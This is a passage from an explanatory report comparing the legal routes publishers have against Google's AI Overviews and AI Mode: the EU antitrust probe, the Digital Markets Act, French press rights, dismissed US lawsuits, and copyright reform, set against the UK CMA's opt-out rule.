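The European Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and creators, according to the Commission's press release *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*. It is also examining whether Google gives itself privileged access to their content, putting rival AI developers at a disadvantage. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025), the concern about Search is that Google may have used publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately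 or letting them refuse.

The investigation also covers YouTube. Creators who upload videos there must let Google use them for purposes that include AI training, while YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on the same videos. The UK rule applies to content that Google collects for search, so it gives creators no comparable control over their uploads.

Google's opt-out addresses the complaint that publishers can't refuse the use of their content in AI search features, but not the complaint about payment. It also doesn't cover the period from early 2025, when AI Overviews began to arrive in the EU, to the summer of 2026, when European sites got the opt-out.

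The Commission's latest reported step was to send publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out. The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), a Reuters story based on a copy of the questionnaire, says it went out in July, with replies due by 28 August. The Commission asked publishers whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision. It also asked about Google's plan, announced in May, to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to Reuters, the replies could determine the outcome of the case.

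Publishers had to reply before Google gave them any click data, so a publisher saying in August that it wouldn't opt out is weak evidence that it was content.

The Commission could find that Google broke the law, order it to stop and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Alternatively, it could accept legally binding commitments from Google without finding that Google broke the law. The Commission hasn't said it is considering commitments, but the questionnaire would help it judge whether a commitment to keep the opt-out was worth accepting.

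A binding commitment could give the Spanish newspaper the guarantee it lacks. A publisher that wanted compensation for past losses would prefer a finding against Google, because national courts in the EU can't contradict that finding when they hear damages claims.

On 30 October, Burnod (2026), in *Google AI Overview*, reported that a coalition of French publishers was complaining to the Commission about AI Overviews and AI Mode. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, names five trade groups and says they supplied evidence from the French launch of AI Overviews on 22 July. Google had already made its opt-out available to every site by 31 August, so the complaint suggests that the groups don't think the opt-out solves their problem.

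The outcome could affect the UK too. The CMA says it will take account of developments elsewhere, such as the Commission's investigation, when it monitors its own rule.

### The EU's rules for large platforms

The EU's Digital Markets Act, like the UK rules, applies without proof of an abuse. The UK system lets the CMA write requirements for one firm, whereas the Act lists the duties of every large platform it covers.

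The Commission used this law against Google twice in July 2026. On 16 July it ordered the company to share search data and open Android to rival AI services, as Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026) reported. Google has since challenged the data-sharing orders in court.

A week later, the European Commission found in its *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) that Google ranks its own services more favourably than those of other companies. These services include price comparison, flights, trains and places to stay.

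These decisions help Google's competitors more than publishers. A hotel booking site may get a better position in the results, and an AI company may get data to improve its search engine. Neither decision addresses whether a newspaper can keep its articles out of an AI Overview, though a stronger competitor to Google might eventually give publishers another large source of visitors.

### France and the right to payment

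In August, a French press trade association also asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews, according to *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The authority fined Google €250 million in March 2024 over a similar problem. EU copyright law gives press publishers the right to refuse or charge for some online uses of their articles, and Google had broken several binding commitments it made in France about how it would negotiate over this right.

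One of the breaches concerned Bard, as Gemini was then called. The authority found that Google had used publishers' articles for Bard without telling them. Until September 2023, publishers also could not refuse this use without affecting how their articles appeared in Google's other services. Publishers made much the same complaint about AI Overviews two years later.

The French route could get publishers paid, while the UK rule leaves payment to negotiation. But the French route protects far fewer sites, because only press publishers have the right to claim a fee. A gardening blog or a shop can use the CMA's opt-out but wouldn't qualify as a press publisher in France.

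### Why a US judge refused to order an opt-out

After Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search, the US Department of Justice asked him for two remedies to help publishers. He rejected both in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2 September 2025).

The first would have banned Google from making exclusive deals for publishers' content, or deals that stopped publishers from offering competitors better terms. Mehta found no evidence that Google had any exclusive deals. Google's economic expert had testified that "everybody's working with everybody else", and nobody had rebutted this.

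The second was the opt-out, which would have let publishers refuse each Google product separately. Mehta had heard from no publisher about it, and wrote that there could be no remedy without evidence. He also wrote that an opt-out for publishers "does not fit the wrong", because Google had broken the law through its contracts with companies that distribute its search engine, such as phone makers, and not through its treatment of websites.

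In any later attempt, Radsch's argument that the missing evidence now exists could address the first reason, since experiments have measured how AI Overviews reduce clicks. It can't address the second, because even perfect evidence of lost visits wouldn't connect those losses to the contracts that made Google Search the default on people's phones.

The Department of Justice also wanted to ban Google from retaliating "in any form" against anyone who used an option in the judgment. Mehta considered this too vague for a court order because it was unclear which acts would count as retaliation. The CMA's ban is narrower. It concerns the ranking and display of pages in search results, so Google can more easily tell what it must not do.

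Both sides have appealed in the search case. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they jointly asked the appeals court to hear oral arguments as early as 9 December 2026.

### Publishers' own lawsuits in the United States

A publisher that brings its own lawsuit against Google doesn't face the same problem of fit, because it can accuse Google of a new offence. But Mehta has dismissed three such lawsuits before trial.

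The owners of local newspapers in Arkansas and Mississippi brought the first suit. Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed it on 20 March 2026, according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026). He gave his reasons in *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al*.

US law generally lets a private company sue over an antitrust violation only if it suffered its loss in the market where competition was restricted. The newspapers said they belonged to the search market both as suppliers, who gave Google articles in return for visitors, and as customers, who got visitors from Google in exchange for those articles.

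Mehta rejected both arguments. The newspapers had lost money in news publishing, which is a different market from search. They also hadn't shown that they bought anything, since Google copies web pages without paying and sites allow this in the hope of getting visitors. Mehta added that the two arguments were inconsistent, because the same visitors couldn't be both what the newspapers bought and what Google gave them in return for their pages.

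The newspapers also accused Google of monopolising online news. They put its share of that market at 66% by counting every visit to Google and YouTube as a visit to a news site, including visits by people who wanted to watch an old music video. Mehta called the inference "utterly fanciful". The weakness was in one badly prepared claim, so it is little guide to what a publisher with better figures might achieve.

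Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, and the education company Chegg had stronger arguments. John Mark Newman, an antitrust expert at the University of Memphis, explained one of them to the Columbia Journalism Review. The companies accused Google of "reciprocal dealing", which means making customers supply something in return for a service. They said publishers had to supply material for AI Overviews if they wanted to appear in search results. In a February 2026 filing described by PPC Land (2026), Penske argued that Google had broken the "fundamental fair exchange" on which the open internet depended. Google called the claims meritless.

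Mehta dismissed both cases on 30 September, mainly because the publishers had no agreement with Google that it could have abused. They expected Google to send them visitors, but "an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*).

The reported grounds for the ruling are narrower than Bryant's reading, which is that antitrust law doesn't apply to AI Overviews of news. According to a summary on a Japanese trade site, *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026), the companies also failed to show that Search and its AI features were separate products, which they needed to do to claim that Google had tied one to the other. They had defined the market too vaguely for a claim of attempted monopolisation. The case ended without a decision on their state-law claims. A publisher with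 a written contract, or a clearer definition of the market, might do better.

The CMA also treated AI answers as a separate product, but the UK's digital markets law let it act on that view without first winning a tying case.

Mehta acknowledged publishers' financial difficulties but said that antitrust law was no substitute for legislation, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026). The UK already had such legislation. The article also mentions a reported Google pilot that pays about 100 publishers for contributions to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini, so some American publishers may get money from Google without a court ruling.

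### Copyright and the UK government

Publishers can also use copyright law, which doesn't require them to prove that Google is dominant. Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports on an early ruling in a US lawsuit over Google's use of creative works to train AI. In September 2025, Judge Eumi Lee dismissed claims about ten AI models because the plaintiffs hadn't connected their works to those models. Gemini wasn't one of the ten, and Lee allowed some infringement claims to proceed.

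The UK government has been considering a change to copyright law, separately from the CMA's work. In December 2024 it proposed letting AI developers train on copyright works unless the owners reserved their rights. This would have made opt-outs the normal way to refuse training by any developer, much as Google-Extended already is for Google's models.

In a progress statement a year later, ministers reported that only 3% of people who had answered through the online form supported the proposal, while 88% wanted the law to require developers to get a licence in every case. Many of those people worked in creative industries, so the result doesn't represent public opinion. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to publish a report and an economic assessment by March 2026. In the report, the government dropped its preference for the proposal and said it needed more evidence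 before changing the law.

A licence requirement would let publishers claim payment from every AI company that copied their work in the UK, which the CMA's rule does not. But companies can train their models elsewhere. In 2025 the picture agency Getty Images dropped its main claim over training against Stability AI, a British developer, because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. The CMA's rule avoids this problem because it depends on where people see the AI answer, not where Google trained the model.

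The government's proposal was also mainly about training. The owner of a recipe site who fears losing visitors to AI Overviews is more concerned about grounding, where the law is harder to apply. Copyright protects a recipe's wording but not the quantities or the cooking time. If an AI Overview gives those facts in different words, the site may lose the visit without having a strong claim over the answer's text.

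### What each route could add

Each route could give publishers something that the UK rule doesn't, but all of them are slower or less certain.

| Route | What it could add | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rules set in advance, such as the Digital Markets Act | An enforceable opt-out across the EU | The Commission hasn't used the Act for this |
| An abuse-of-dominance case | A penalty for past conduct, fairer terms on payment and rights for YouTube creators | The Commission has to prove an abuse and has no deadline |
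| Private lawsuits | Damages for visits already lost | A court has to accept the legal theory, and Mehta has rejected several |
| Copyright | Payment from any AI company, including for past training | Exceptions, training abroad and the lack of protection for facts |

The clearest gap in the UK rule is that it doesn't let publishers recover past losses. Suppose AI Overviews cost a British magazine £50,000 in advertising between their UK launch in 2024 and December 2026, when the rule took effect. The magazine can now opt out, but to recover the £50,000 it would have to show that Google broke another law, such as the UK's own ban on abusing a dominant position.

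The magazine would also have to prove how much of its loss AI Overviews had caused. Simply comparing its traffic before and after the launch wouldn't be enough, since that method overstated the loss about threefold in the Wikipedia study. If the same were true of the magazine, a £50,000 fall in revenue would support a claim for roughly £17,000, which might not cover its legal fees.
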